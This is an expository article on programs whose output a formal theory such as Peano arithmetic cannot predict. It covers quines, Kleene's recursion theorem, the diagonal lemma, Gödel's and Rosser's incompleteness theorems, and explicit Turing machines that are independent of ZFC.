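# Programs Whose Output a Formal Theory Cannot Predict, and the Limits of Self-Prediction

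## Programs, proofs and what it means to predict an output

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, and almost every mathematician believes it is consistent. Yet there is a short, deterministic computer program with no input whose output PA cannot settle. The program runs forever and outputs nothing, but PA cannot prove that it will not output 7, or any other number. A slightly stronger theory can prove that it outputs nothing. The program searches PA's proofs for statements about its own output, and every consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a program like this. The result is closely related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can predict what all programs do. Researchers who model agents that reason about their own choices have since used the same construction, because such an agent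 also consults proofs about what it will do.

### Programs and formal theories

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows one step at a time, with as much time and memory as it needs. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined such a machine precisely, with each step determined by the machine's internal condition and the symbol it is scanning. Turing also encoded each machine's table of instructions as a whole number. For example, the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever has a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. We can therefore refer to "program e", where e is a number.

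The programs below take no input, since any input can be written into the program itself. A program halts when it reaches an instruction to stop, and "e outputs n" means that program e halts with the number n as its result. So a program has at most one output, and a program that never halts has none.

A formal theory T is a set of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a computer can check whether a text is a correct proof. The axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Since a computer can check proofs, it can also list them. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) describes a crude way to do this. The computer goes through every string of text in order of length (one empty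 string, 256 strings of one character, 65,536 of two), checks whether each is a proof, and keeps those that are. This is far too slow to be practical, but it eventually finds every proof.

PA's language refers only to numbers, so we must translate a claim about a program before PA can prove or refute it. We can do this with Gödel's method of coding everything as numbers. A run of a program is a sequence of snapshots, each recording the machine's memory and internal state. We code each snapshot as a number, then use some number theory to code the whole sequence as a single number. "Program e outputs n" then becomes "there is a number s that codes a run of program e, where each snapshot follows from the previous one by e's instructions and the last is a halt with result n." We can check by calculation whether a particular s fits that description. Logicians call a statement of this form, which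 asserts that some finite search succeeds, a Σ1 statement.

Proofs are also finite texts, so they can be coded as numbers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* expresses "T proves A" as the Σ1 statement that some number codes a proof of A in T. The arithmetical version of "T is consistent", written Con(T), is the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Fenner describes Con(T) using a program called FindContradiction, which lists T's proofs and halts if it finds a contradiction. Con(T) is then the statement that FindContradiction never halts.

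### Two kinds of prediction

T makes a positive prediction about a program e if it proves "e outputs n", and a negative prediction if it proves "e does not output n". A negative prediction gives less information because it rules out only n, leaving open whether e outputs some other number or runs forever.

T proves every true statement of the form "e outputs n". Suppose e halts with output n after k steps, and let s be the number that codes the sequence of snapshots of this run. Each step from one snapshot to the next is a calculation with particular numbers, which T can verify in the same way that it proves 2 + 2 = 4. Together, these calculations prove in T that s codes a run of e ending in n, and therefore that such a number exists. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, find this argument in Turing's own paper. In modern terms, if a program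 ever prints a 0, its history up to that point is finite, so PA can express and verify the whole history. The same reasoning applies to every true Σ1 statement, because T can verify a particular number that makes the statement true.

If a program halts, PA can also prove which numbers it does not output. PA proves that a program has at most one output, so once it has proved "e outputs 7" it can prove "e does not output 8", and likewise for every other number. Every program that halts is therefore predictable, though the proof may not help anyone who wants the output before the program finishes, since it contains the entire run and takes longer to write out than the program takes to run. A shorter proof may or may not exist.

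An ordinary program can therefore avoid prediction by T permanently only if it never halts. There are two ways to change the setup so that a halting program can avoid prediction. The first is to give the program an oracle, an idealised device that immediately answers whether T proves a given statement. T cannot check a "no" answer by calculation, so the program's run no longer provides a proof of its output. The second is to count only proofs up to a certain length. T can then still prove the output, but only with a proof longer than the limit.

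T can prove that some programs run forever. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a program stuck in a repeating loop is an easy case, because the repetition shows that it will never halt. The hard cases are programs that neither halt nor repeat. For example, a program that searches for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ tries larger and larger numbers, and no finite part of its run shows that it will never succeed. Mathematicians have proved that it never will, but the proof took an idea, whereas we can prove that a program halts just by running it until it does. For any particular k, T can prove that a program that never halts has not halted after k steps, but it may be unable to prove the general statement that covers all k at once.

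### Consistent, Σ1-sound and sound

How much to trust a prediction depends on the theory used to prove it. A theory T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Σ1-soundness is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. It requires every Σ1 statement that T proves to be true, so if T proves that a program halts, the program does halt.

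If a theory T is consistent, its negative predictions are correct, even if it proves falsehoods about other things. Suppose T proves "e does not output n", but e does output n. Then T also proves "e outputs n", because the run can be written out as a proof in T, so T is inconsistent.

Consistency does not guarantee that a theory's positive predictions are true. The standard example is PA + not-Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, so if PA is consistent, the new theory is too. But the new theory proves that FindContradiction, searching PA's proofs, will halt. If PA is consistent, FindContradiction never halts, so the new theory is not Σ1-sound.

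No proof in the theory reveals the error. The theory proves that PA has a proof of a contradiction, but never proves how long it is, and for each particular length it proves that PA has no such proof that short. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, compares this kind of theory to a government that denies a fire at its nuclear reactor. The denial is false from the start, but the government contradicts itself only when it admits the fire.

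If a Σ1-sound theory proves that program e outputs n, then e does output n, because "e outputs n" is a Σ1 statement. Full soundness adds something only for more complicated statements, such as "this program prints infinitely many digits", which says that for every n there is a stage by which the program has printed n digits. A Σ1-sound theory can prove false statements of this kind.

Models give another way to see what an unsound theory describes. A model of T is a collection of objects, with an addition and a multiplication, in which all of T's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA, but PA has others. By Gödel's completeness theorem, T proves exactly those statements that hold in every model of T. So if T does not prove "e does not output n", then e outputs n in some model of T. Suppose that e in fact runs forever. The model must contain an object s that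 fits the arithmetical description "codes a run of e ending in n", and T proves of each ordinary number that it does not fit. So s is an extra element, larger than every ordinary number. Such elements are called nonstandard numbers, and a model that contains them is called a nonstandard model. As *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* (2022) explains, it makes sense to run a program inside a nonstandard model for a nonstandard number of steps and read off its output. Nobody outside the model can reproduce that run, because its number of steps is not an ordinary number. So when T leaves open that e outputs n, this means that e outputs n in some model of T, and it gives no reason to expect n from a real computer.

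### No algorithm predicts every program

Turing's theorem is about algorithms, and its quickest proof, which Hamkins and Nenu give, is about output. Suppose some algorithm could decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever print a 0. Then we could build a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and uses the algorithm to decide whether p, given its own text, ever prints a 0. If the answer is yes, q halts without printing a 0. If the answer is no, q prints a 0. When q is given its own text, it prints a 0 if and only if it does not, so the algorithm cannot exist. The same argument shows that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program halts. In that version, q uses the algorithm to decide whether p halts on its own text, then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no.

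Textbooks credit this argument to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar proof to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the phrase "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, and his proof assumes a test that tells whether any given machine goes on printing digits forever. A machine H applies this test to machine number 1, number 2 and so on, and prints the first digit of the first machine that passes, the second digit of the second, and so on. H isn't built to do the opposite of what the test predicts. If the test works, H never gets stuck, so H itself prints forever and should pass. But H eventually reaches its own number. If it is the fiftieth machine to pass, it must work out its own fiftieth digit, and its only instruction for doing so is to work out its own fiftieth digit, so it never prints another one.

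Both arguments show that every candidate algorithm fails on some program. But for any single program e, some algorithm gives the right answer, because either the one that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is correct about e, even if nobody can tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing two senses of "undecidable". A class of questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers them all, and a single statement is undecidable in T if T neither proves nor refutes it. The puzzle about PA is of the second kind. It concerns one fixed theory and one fixed program, and a different theory may well settle it.

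If a sound theory T proved or refuted every statement, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by listing T's proofs until it reached a proof of "e halts" or "e does not halt". No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so, as Oberhoff argues, for every sound T there is a program that T can prove neither to halt nor to run forever. This argument does not identify such a program, but FindContradiction is one. If T is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem implies that T cannot prove that FindContradiction runs forever. If T is also Σ1-sound, it cannot prove that FindContradiction halts.

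People have built such machines in full. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described one with 7,910 internal states for ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which form a far stronger theory than PA. Later machines are much smaller. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 215-state machine from October 2026 that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the ZFC axioms without the axiom of choice. It also lists a 372-state machine from February 2026 that PA cannot prove either halts or runs forever.

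T can still rule out almost every output of FindContradiction. Suppose the program outputs 0 if it ever finds a contradiction. T cannot prove that it does not output 0, but T easily proves that it does not output any other number, since 0 is the only number its instructions allow. For T to be unable to rule out any number, a program has to search T's proofs for statements about its own behaviour. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) gives a simple example of such a search, a machine M that lists the theorems of T and stops when it finds the theorem that M does not stop. The description of M mentions M itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such a program can be written.

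## How a program can use its own source code

A program that searches for theorems about itself, like the machine M, needs a description of itself in its instructions. We can provide one by putting only part of the program's text into the program, along with instructions for building the rest. The program can't contain its whole text in quotation marks, because it would then be longer than itself. This way, we also don't need the finished text of M to write its instructions, which would be circular because the instructions are part of that text.

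### A program that prints its own text

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own text, without opening the file that contains it. Arbital's *Quine* gives a two-line example by Nate Soares in the programming language Python. With one name changed, it looks like this:

```python
template = 'template = {gap}\nprint(template.format(gap=repr(template)))'
print(template.format(gap=repr(template)))
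```

The first line stores a string called `template`. The string is the text of the whole program, except that it has the marker `{gap}` where the quoted string itself should appear. The characters `\n` stand for a line break. In the second line, `repr(template)` produces the string in quotation marks, with the line break written as `\n`, and `format` replaces the marker with this quoted string. The result is `template = `, followed by the quoted string, a line break and the program's second line, which matches the program's text character for character.

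The program uses the string twice, once as a template and once, in quotation marks, as the text that fills it. MIT's *Deep Computability* lecture slides give an English version, "Print two copies of the following, the second copy in quotes", followed by the same words in quotes. Carrying out this instruction reproduces the whole text.

Just before the second line prints, the computer has the program's complete text in memory, so the program can use that text in other ways. If we change `print(...)` to `print(len(...))` in both lines, where `len` counts characters, the program prints 126, the number of characters in its own two lines, counting the line break. It could also print its text backwards, or search a theory's proofs for statements about that text.

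### Kleene's recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for every computable use of a program's text. The theorem got little fanfare. According to Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene stated and proved it in the last two lines of one section of a short note. For programs without input, it is:

> For every program f that takes one input, there is a program e that takes no input and behaves exactly as f does on input e.

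So if f halts on input e with output n, then e outputs n, and if f runs forever on input e, so does e.

The proof needs a substitution function, sub. If p is a program that takes one input and n is a text, then sub(p, n) is the program we get by writing n into p as its input, so that it no longer takes any. Computing sub is only text editing, so it always finishes, even if the resulting program would run forever. We now build e in three steps.

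1. Let d(p) = sub(p, p). This is the program that runs p on p's own text.
2. Let b be the one-input program with the instructions "take the input p, work out the text d(p), and run f on that text".
3. Let e = d(b).

By step 1, e runs b on the text of b. By step 2, b then computes the text d(b) and runs f on it. Since d(b) is e, this means e runs f on e, as the theorem requires.

The construction is not circular, because we start with f, write b using only f and sub, and then get e from b by editing text. In the quine, b corresponds to the template, sub to `repr` and `format`, and f to the instruction to print.

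A machine that uses its own description constructs it during the first part of its run rather than starting with it on the tape, as Fenner (2024) points out in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*. In the version of the theorem that Case and Ralston (2016) use in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, making the copy takes only time proportional to the program's length. We can therefore treat "obtain your own description", as the MIT slides phrase it, as an ordinary instruction. Fenner also proves a version, due to Raymond Smullyan, in which two programs do different tasks and each can use the text of both.

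Hartley Rogers gave an equivalent form of the theorem: for any computable function h that turns every program text into a program text, some program e behaves the same as h(e). This follows from Kleene's form when f is the program "on input e, work out h(e) and run it". The program e is a fixed point of h only in its behaviour. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) gives the example h(n) = n + 1, where programs are identified by number. Here e and h(e) are always different programs, but the theorem implies that some two consecutively numbered programs behave identically.

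### The diagonal lemma

The same construction works for sentences. A formula A(x), such as "x is even", becomes a sentence when we put a particular number in place of x. Every formula and every sentence has a code number, and ⌜G⌝ stands for the code of G. The diagonal lemma is that for every formula A(x) there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ A(⌜G⌝).

In words, PA proves that G holds if and only if the code of G has property A.

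In *The Diagonal Lemma*, Heck first explains the idea in English, with the nonsense word "blurg" as the variable. To diagonalise an expression is to replace "blurg" in it with the expression's own quotation. Diagonalising "blurg contains four words" gives "'blurg contains four words' contains four words", which is true. Diagonalising "the diagonalisation of blurg is long" gives "the diagonalisation of 'the diagonalisation of blurg is long' is long". The subject of this last sentence describes how to build an expression, and following the description produces the sentence itself. *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* stresses that such a sentence refers to itself without a word like "this".

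Arithmetic uses code numbers in place of quotations. If a formula has code n, then diag(n) is the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variable with the number n. Raatikainen (2015), in *The Diagonalization Lemma*, notes that this substitution is mechanical, so the language of arithmetic can express "diag(x) = y". The proof then has the same three steps.

1. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that diag(x) = y and A(y)".
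2. Let k be the code of B(x).
3. Let G be the sentence B(k).

By definition, diag(k) is the code of the sentence we get by putting k into the formula with code k. That sentence is B(k), which is G, so diag(k) = ⌜G⌝. This is a calculation with particular numbers, so PA can prove the result and prove that no other y equals diag(k). G is the statement that some y equals diag(k) and has property A, so PA proves that G is equivalent to A(⌜G⌝).

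| Part | Programs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| What we start with | a program f | a formula A(x) |
| Self-substitution | d(p) = sub(p, p) | diag(n) |
| Self-substitution, then f or A | b: work out d(p), run f on it | B(x): diag(x) has property A |
| Result | e = d(b) | G = B(k), with code diag(k) |

Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, answer the charge of circularity in the same way as for programs, by pointing out that we write the formula before we substitute its code, and that no step needs a sentence we have not yet built. G does not contain its own code, and in the usual coding schemes it can't, as Raatikainen mentions. It contains k, and its own code is calculated from k. *Self-reference Upfront* (2020) distinguishes sentences that contain a term for their own code from sentences that refer to themselves by quantification. G is of the second kind, since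 it refers to its own code through "there is a y".

### A table, its diagonal and a change

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates a 1969 theorem of F. William Lawvere in terms of sets and functions and derives many classical results from it. The argument starts with a table whose rows and columns have the same labels, such as this one:

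| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0. Swapping 0s and 1s gives 1, 0, 1, which is not a row of the table because it differs from row 0 in column 0, row 1 in column 1 and row 2 in column 2. Adding 1, 0, 1 as a new row would not help, because the larger table has a longer diagonal, and swapping its 0s and 1s gives a sequence that differs from every row, including the new one.

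In general, write E(r, c) for the entry in row r and column c, and let α be any way of changing values. The changed diagonal has α(E(c, c)) in column c. If it is the same as row r, then in column r we get

E(r, r) = α(E(r, r)),

so α leaves the value E(r, r) fixed. It follows that if α leaves no value fixed, the changed diagonal is missing from the table. Conversely, if we know that the changed diagonal is one of the rows, α must leave some value fixed. (The diagonal is only the simplest choice. Yanofsky shows that we can take any one entry from each column, as long as we reach every row.)

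In Georg Cantor's theorem, the rows are sets of whole numbers S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, and an entry is 1 if the column's number belongs to the row's set. The swapped diagonal describes the set of all n that do not belong to Sₙ. This set is missing from the list, so no list contains every set of whole numbers. In the halting problem, the rows are programs, the columns are inputs, and an entry records whether the program halts on the input. If an algorithm could compute the entries, we could write a program whose row was the swapped diagonal.

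Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for arithmetic. The proof can use a table with a row for each formula with one variable and a column for each such formula's code. Each entry is the truth value of the sentence we get by putting the column's code into the row's formula. Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) that held for exactly the codes of true sentences. Then "diag(x) is not the code of a true sentence" would also be a formula, where diag(x) is the code of the sentence we get by putting x into the formula with code x. Its row would be the diagonal with every truth value swapped. This is impossible, because the row would have to differ from itself where it crosses the diagonal.

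Gödel's first incompleteness theorem comes from replacing truth with provability in T, which arithmetic can express. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". Higuchi sets out which assumption each half of the theorem needs. A consistent T does not prove G, because if it did, it could verify that proof and would also prove "T proves G", which contradicts G. A Σ1-sound T does not refute G either, because it would then prove "T proves G", which is a false Σ1 statement.

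### Harmless fixed points and contradictions

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a self-referring program for every f, and the diagonal lemma guarantees a self-referring sentence for every A. Most of these programs and sentences are harmless. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to write a program that accepts its own text and rejects everything else, and another that computes factorials by running itself on n − 1 and multiplying the result by n.

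A program written to reverse its own answer need not produce a contradiction. One of Fenner's exercises is about a program that runs itself, then accepts if the run rejected and rejects if it accepted. This resembles the liar paradox, but the program runs forever. If it halted after some number of steps, the inner run would take the same number of steps, which is impossible because the inner run has to finish first. The reversal leaves this outcome unchanged, because a run that never ends gives no answer to reverse.

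A contradiction appears once we also assume that something always gives the right answer. For example, the program q does the opposite of what a supposedly perfect algorithm predicts. Similarly, if T proved True(⌜H⌝) ↔ H for every sentence H, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "L is not true", and therefore to its own negation. Provability does not lead to this contradiction, because a statement can be true without being provable. The same construction instead shows a limit on what T proves. Yanofsky views all such arguments as showing limitations, and holds that a paradox results from ignoring one.

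The table scheme does not cover everything we need. According to *The gate of self-address* (2026), Lawvere's theorem requires a change to programs to depend only on what the programs do, whereas Kleene's theorem does not. The program that prints its own length, 126, violates Lawvere's requirement, because a longer program with the same output would have a different length to report. Searching for proofs about a program also depends on its text. Case and Ralston show that for any sound T, every one-input program has an equivalent that is only modestly longer and slower but that T cannot prove equivalent to it.

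Sentences raise a similar difficulty. Yanofsky's proof of the diagonal lemma treats provably equivalent formulas as the same entry. Higuchi warns that this needs care because two equivalent formulas have different codes, so a property like "x is even" can hold for one code and fail for the other. The step-by-step proofs above avoid both problems because they work directly with texts and codes.

### PA can verify the construction

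The arguments about self-predicting programs are carried out partly inside T, so T itself must prove, with one proof covering every n, that e outputs n if and only if f outputs n on input e. Case and Ralston state that PA proves the recursion theorem completely, and since T includes PA's axioms, T does too.

PA can prove by direct calculation that d(b) is the text e, since this is a fact about particular texts. The rest of the proof has to be general, because f may run forever on input e, and then no finite calculation covers the whole run. PA proves by induction that once e has built its text, every further step of its run matches a step of f's run on e. Writing this out requires a program that can run other programs and a proof in PA that it runs them correctly. Case and Ralston describe that proof as trivial but tedious.

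How we define "running a program" in arithmetic matters, however. Case and Ralston construct an odd definition for programs with one input. Under it, program p on input x first spends x steps looking for a proof in T that two different programs, run in this odd way, compute the same function. If the search succeeds, p outputs its own number. Otherwise it runs as usual. If T had such a proof, every program would output its own number on every large enough input, so no two programs would compute the same function and T would have proved a falsehood. So if T is sound, the search always fails, and the odd definition agrees with the ordinary one for every program and every input. But T cannot prove that the two definitions agree, and under the odd definition it cannot prove all the facts that the construction of e relies on.

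The ordinary step-by-step definition does not have this obstacle, and PA proves that e behaves as f does on input e. Whatever PA proves holds in every model of PA, so this is also true in nonstandard models, even when the run takes a nonstandard number of steps.

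## A program that contradicts every proof about its output

The recursion theorem lets us write instructions that mention the program they belong to. For a formal theory T that includes PA's axioms, the diagonal program D is:

```
for each proof P in T, shortest first:
    if P proves "D does not output n" for some number n:
        output n and halt
```

In the notation of Kleene's theorem, f is the program that takes an input e, lists T's proofs until one of them proves "e does not output n" for some n, and then outputs n. D is the program that behaves as f does when f is given D's own text. The proofs can be listed in any order, as long as D reaches each one eventually.

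Suppose T's 5,000th proof were a proof that D does not output 7, and no earlier proof ruled out an output of D. D would reach that proof, output 7 and halt. T's prediction would then be false, and since a consistent theory's negative predictions are always correct, T would be inconsistent.

### D never halts, but T cannot rule out any output

Write T + A for the theory that has the statement A as an axiom in addition to T's own axioms. If T is consistent, then:

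1. D never halts.
2. For every number n, the theory T + "D outputs n" is consistent.

To prove (1), suppose that D halts with output n. D outputs n only after finding a proof in T of "D does not output n", so T proves that statement. But D's run is finite and can be checked in T one snapshot at a time, so T also proves "D outputs n". This makes T inconsistent, contrary to our assumption.

To prove (2), suppose that T + "D outputs n" is inconsistent. Then T proves "D does not output n". D's search would reach this proof unless it had already halted at a proof about some other number. Either way, D halts, which contradicts (1).

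So D outputs nothing, and T cannot rule out any number as D's output. T also cannot prove that D outputs any particular number. If T proved "D outputs 7", for example, it would also prove "D does not output 8", because a program has at most one output, and D would then find a proof that makes it halt.

By (2), for every n there is a nonstandard model of T in which D outputs n. In that model, D halts when it reaches a "proof" coded by a nonstandard number. Gitman (2016) explains in *Computable processes can produce arbitrary outputs in nonstandard models* that FindContradiction, which searches PA's proofs, also halts in every model of PA + not-Con(PA). But FindContradiction can give only one output, whereas D can output any number, depending on the model.

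### PA proves that D halts exactly when T is inconsistent

The argument for (1) is elementary enough for PA to carry out. PA proves

D halts ↔ T is inconsistent.

From right to left, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including "D does not output 0", so D's search succeeds. (D might not output 0, because it may find a proof about some other number first.)

For the left-to-right direction, we repeat the argument for (1) inside PA. That argument used the fact that T can verify D's run. For any particular run this is a calculation, but here we need a single PA proof that, for every n, if D outputs n, then T proves "D outputs n". PA proves this by induction on the number of steps. T can prove what the first snapshot of the run is. If T can prove what the snapshot after k steps is, then it can also prove what the snapshot after k + 1 steps is, by calculating one more step. So T can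 prove what the last snapshot is, including the output. The full proof is long because it has to describe T's proofs in the language of arithmetic. Oberhoff takes the corresponding step "with some faith".

T includes PA's axioms, so T also proves that if T is consistent, D never halts. T could therefore predict D if it could also prove that T is consistent.

### Both incompleteness theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that a theory like T, if it is consistent, leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted. "D outputs 7" is such a statement, as we have just seen. (Gödel's own version assumed more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

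The second theorem is that T, if consistent, does not prove Con(T). Suppose T did prove Con(T). T also proves "if T is consistent, then D never halts", so it would prove that D never halts, and in particular that D does not output 0. D would find that proof or an earlier one like it and halt. By the equivalence above, T would be inconsistent.

We have proved only that D never halts *if T is consistent*. T can formalise all of our reasoning, so it proves this too, although it cannot prove that D never halts. Anyone who concludes that D never halts is also relying on a belief that T is consistent. In a discussion of Oberhoff's essay, Scott Aaronson used this point against the idea that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people. He argued that mathematicians aren't absolutely certain that their axioms are consistent, any more than a machine would be.

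### A stronger theory predicts D but has its own diagonal program

The theory T + Con(T), which we call T₁, proves that D never halts, so it rules out every output of D. But T₁ has its own diagonal program, D₁, which is the same as D except that it searches T₁'s proofs for statements about D₁. If T₁ is consistent, it cannot rule out any output of D₁. The theory T₁ + Con(T₁) predicts both D and D₁, but there is a third program that it cannot predict, and so on. Even if we combine all the theories in this sequence into one, a computer can still list the combined theory's proofs, so that theory also has a diagonal program.

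No program in this sequence is unpredictable for every theory. D₁ defeats T₁, and the next theory settles it with one more axiom.

We have to check that each new theory is consistent. If T is Σ1-sound, then T₁ is also Σ1-sound, and therefore consistent. Suppose that T₁ proves a Σ1 statement A. Then T proves "T is inconsistent or A". This is also a Σ1 statement, because a single search can look for either a contradiction in T or something that makes A true. Since T is Σ1-sound, the statement is true, and since T is consistent, A must be true. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so if PA is Σ1-sound, we can start from PA and keep adding consistency axioms without ever producing a contradiction.

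If T is consistent but not Σ1-sound, adding Con(T) can produce a contradiction immediately.

### A theory that wrongly proves that D halts

The theory T = PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. T proves that PA is inconsistent. Every proof in PA is also a proof in T, so T proves its own inconsistency, and T + Con(T) is therefore contradictory. PA proves that D halts if and only if T is inconsistent, so T also proves that D halts.

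This prediction is false, because T is consistent and so D never halts. T can make this mistake because it is not Σ1-sound.

Although T proves that D outputs some number, it never proves which one. A proof of "D outputs 7" would give a proof of "D does not output 8", and D would halt. T cannot even prove that the output lies in a particular finite range. If T proved that D outputs a number below 1,000, it would also prove that D does not output 1,000, and again D would halt.

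The false axiom doesn't help with PA's own diagonal program, D′, either. Since T proves that PA is inconsistent, it proves that D′ halts. Suppose T also proved that D′ does not output 7. Then PA would prove "if PA is inconsistent, D′ does not output 7". But PA already proves "if PA is consistent, D′ does not output 7", because in that case D′ never halts. PA would therefore prove that D′ does not output 7, which a consistent PA cannot do. The same argument works for every other number, so T proves that D′ halts but cannot rule out any number as its output.

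### A program that waits for a positive prediction

A more obvious way to write a program that contradicts predictions is to have it wait for a proof of its output and then output something else. Let E be the program:

```
for each proof P in T, shortest first:
    if P proves "E outputs n" for some number n:
        output n + 1 and halt
```

If E halts with output n + 1, then T has proved "E outputs n". T can also verify the run and prove "E outputs n + 1". Since T proves that E has at most one output, T is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, E never halts, and T proves no statement of the form "E outputs n". Conversely, an inconsistent T proves "E outputs 0", so E halts. PA can prove that E never halts if and only if T is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove that E never halts.

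But T can easily prove that E does not output 0. If E outputs anything, it outputs n + 1 for some n, and n + 1 is never 0. This proof does not depend on whether E's search succeeds, and finding it does not affect E, which searches only for proofs of the form "E outputs n".

We could close the gap at 0 by pairing 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on. When the program finds a proof that it outputs one number in a pair, it would output the other. Then the instructions alone would not exclude any number. But we still could not repeat the argument for (2), because if T proved that this program does not output 5, the program would keep searching, and no contradiction would follow.

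D avoids this problem because it reacts to negative predictions. Any positive prediction implies negative ones, so a program that makes every negative prediction fail also makes every positive prediction fail. E is a counterexample to the converse.

### Gödel's sentence and Rosser's sentence

Gödel's sentence G is provably equivalent to "T does not prove G". PA proves that G is also equivalent to "D never halts", because both are equivalent to Con(T). If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including G, so G is false. If T is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. Con(T) is also equivalent to the statement that FindContradiction never halts, and to the statement that M never halts, where M is the machine that halts when it finds a proof that it does not halt. PA proves that if any one of D, M and FindContradiction halts, they all do.

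A consistent T cannot prove that D never halts, but it may wrongly prove that D halts, as PA + not-Con(PA) does. We therefore need Σ1-soundness to show that T leaves the question open. Likewise, consistency alone does not rule out that T refutes its own Gödel sentence.

Rosser's solution was to use a sentence R that is provably equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a shorter proof of not-R". Oberhoff turns the idea into a program, B:

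```
for each proof P in T, shortest first:
    if P proves "B never halts": halt
    if P proves "B halts": loop forever
```

Suppose that T is consistent and proves "B halts". Then T does not prove "B never halts", so B eventually reaches a proof of "B halts" and starts looping. T can prove that B reaches this loop and that the loop never ends, so T also proves "B never halts", which contradicts its consistency. If T instead proves "B never halts", then B reaches that proof and halts. T can prove this too, so it is again inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves neither statement, and the argument does not require Σ1-soundness.

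MIT's *Lecture 13*, on deep computability, uses a similar program that always halts once it finds a proof. It rejects if it finds a proof that it accepts, and accepts if it finds a proof that it does not accept. Because it halts in both cases, T only has to verify finite runs.

D gives Rosser's result without a second kind of search, because it has more than one possible output. Like Rosser's sentence, "D outputs 7" compares the positions of proofs. It is true if and only if T has a proof of "D does not output 7" that comes before every proof of "D does not output m" for any other m. The statement that D halts behaves like Gödel's sentence, while statements about its particular outputs behave like Rosser's, so PA + not-Con(PA) can prove that D halts but cannot prove "D outputs 7" or "D does not output 7".

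The statement "D does not output 7" is also weaker than Con(T). Suppose that T + "D does not output 7" proved Con(T). It would then prove that D never halts, and so that D does not output 8. T alone would therefore prove "either D outputs 7 or D does not output 8". Since D cannot output both 7 and 8, T would prove that D does not output 8, which is impossible if T is consistent.

Even if we added "D does not output n" to T as an axiom for every ordinary number n, the resulting theory would not prove that D never halts. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the new axioms. Suppose a proof that D never halts used only the axioms for 0 to 99. By the argument of the last paragraph, T alone would then prove "D does not output 100", but T cannot prove this. The extended theory therefore has models in which D halts and outputs a nonstandard number.

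### Turing machines that ZFC cannot predict

These theorems apply to ZFC as well as PA, because ZFC can define the whole numbers and prove PA's axioms about them. Since 2015, researchers and hobbyists have been writing explicit Turing machines whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle and trying to make them as small as possible.

The size of these machines is their number of states, given two symbols and a blank starting tape. Each state has one instruction for each symbol, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to go to next, so a machine with 215 states has at most 430 instructions. A universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape, can be tiny because most of the complexity is in the program it reads. Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that a machine that starts on a blank tape has no program to read, so its states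 have to contain the whole search.

Adam Yedidia's 2015 thesis, which shares its title with the later paper *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described the first explicit machine, which had 340,943 states. It also gave a 7,902-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The same search takes only a few lines in an ordinary programming language.

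By May 2016 Yedidia and Aaronson had a machine with 7,910 states. They wrote its program in Laconic, a language they designed for the purpose, and a compiler translated the program into states. The machine tests a statement about graphs (networks of points and lines) that comes from the logician Harvey Friedman and implies that ZFC is consistent. According to bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, they noted that listing ZFC's theorems instead would take a large number of states. Aaronson explains in *Three announcements* that the analysis of the machine relied on a stronger assumption, the large-cardinal axiom SRP, which asserts that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. Friedman has not published a proof of the result about graphs that the machine depends on.

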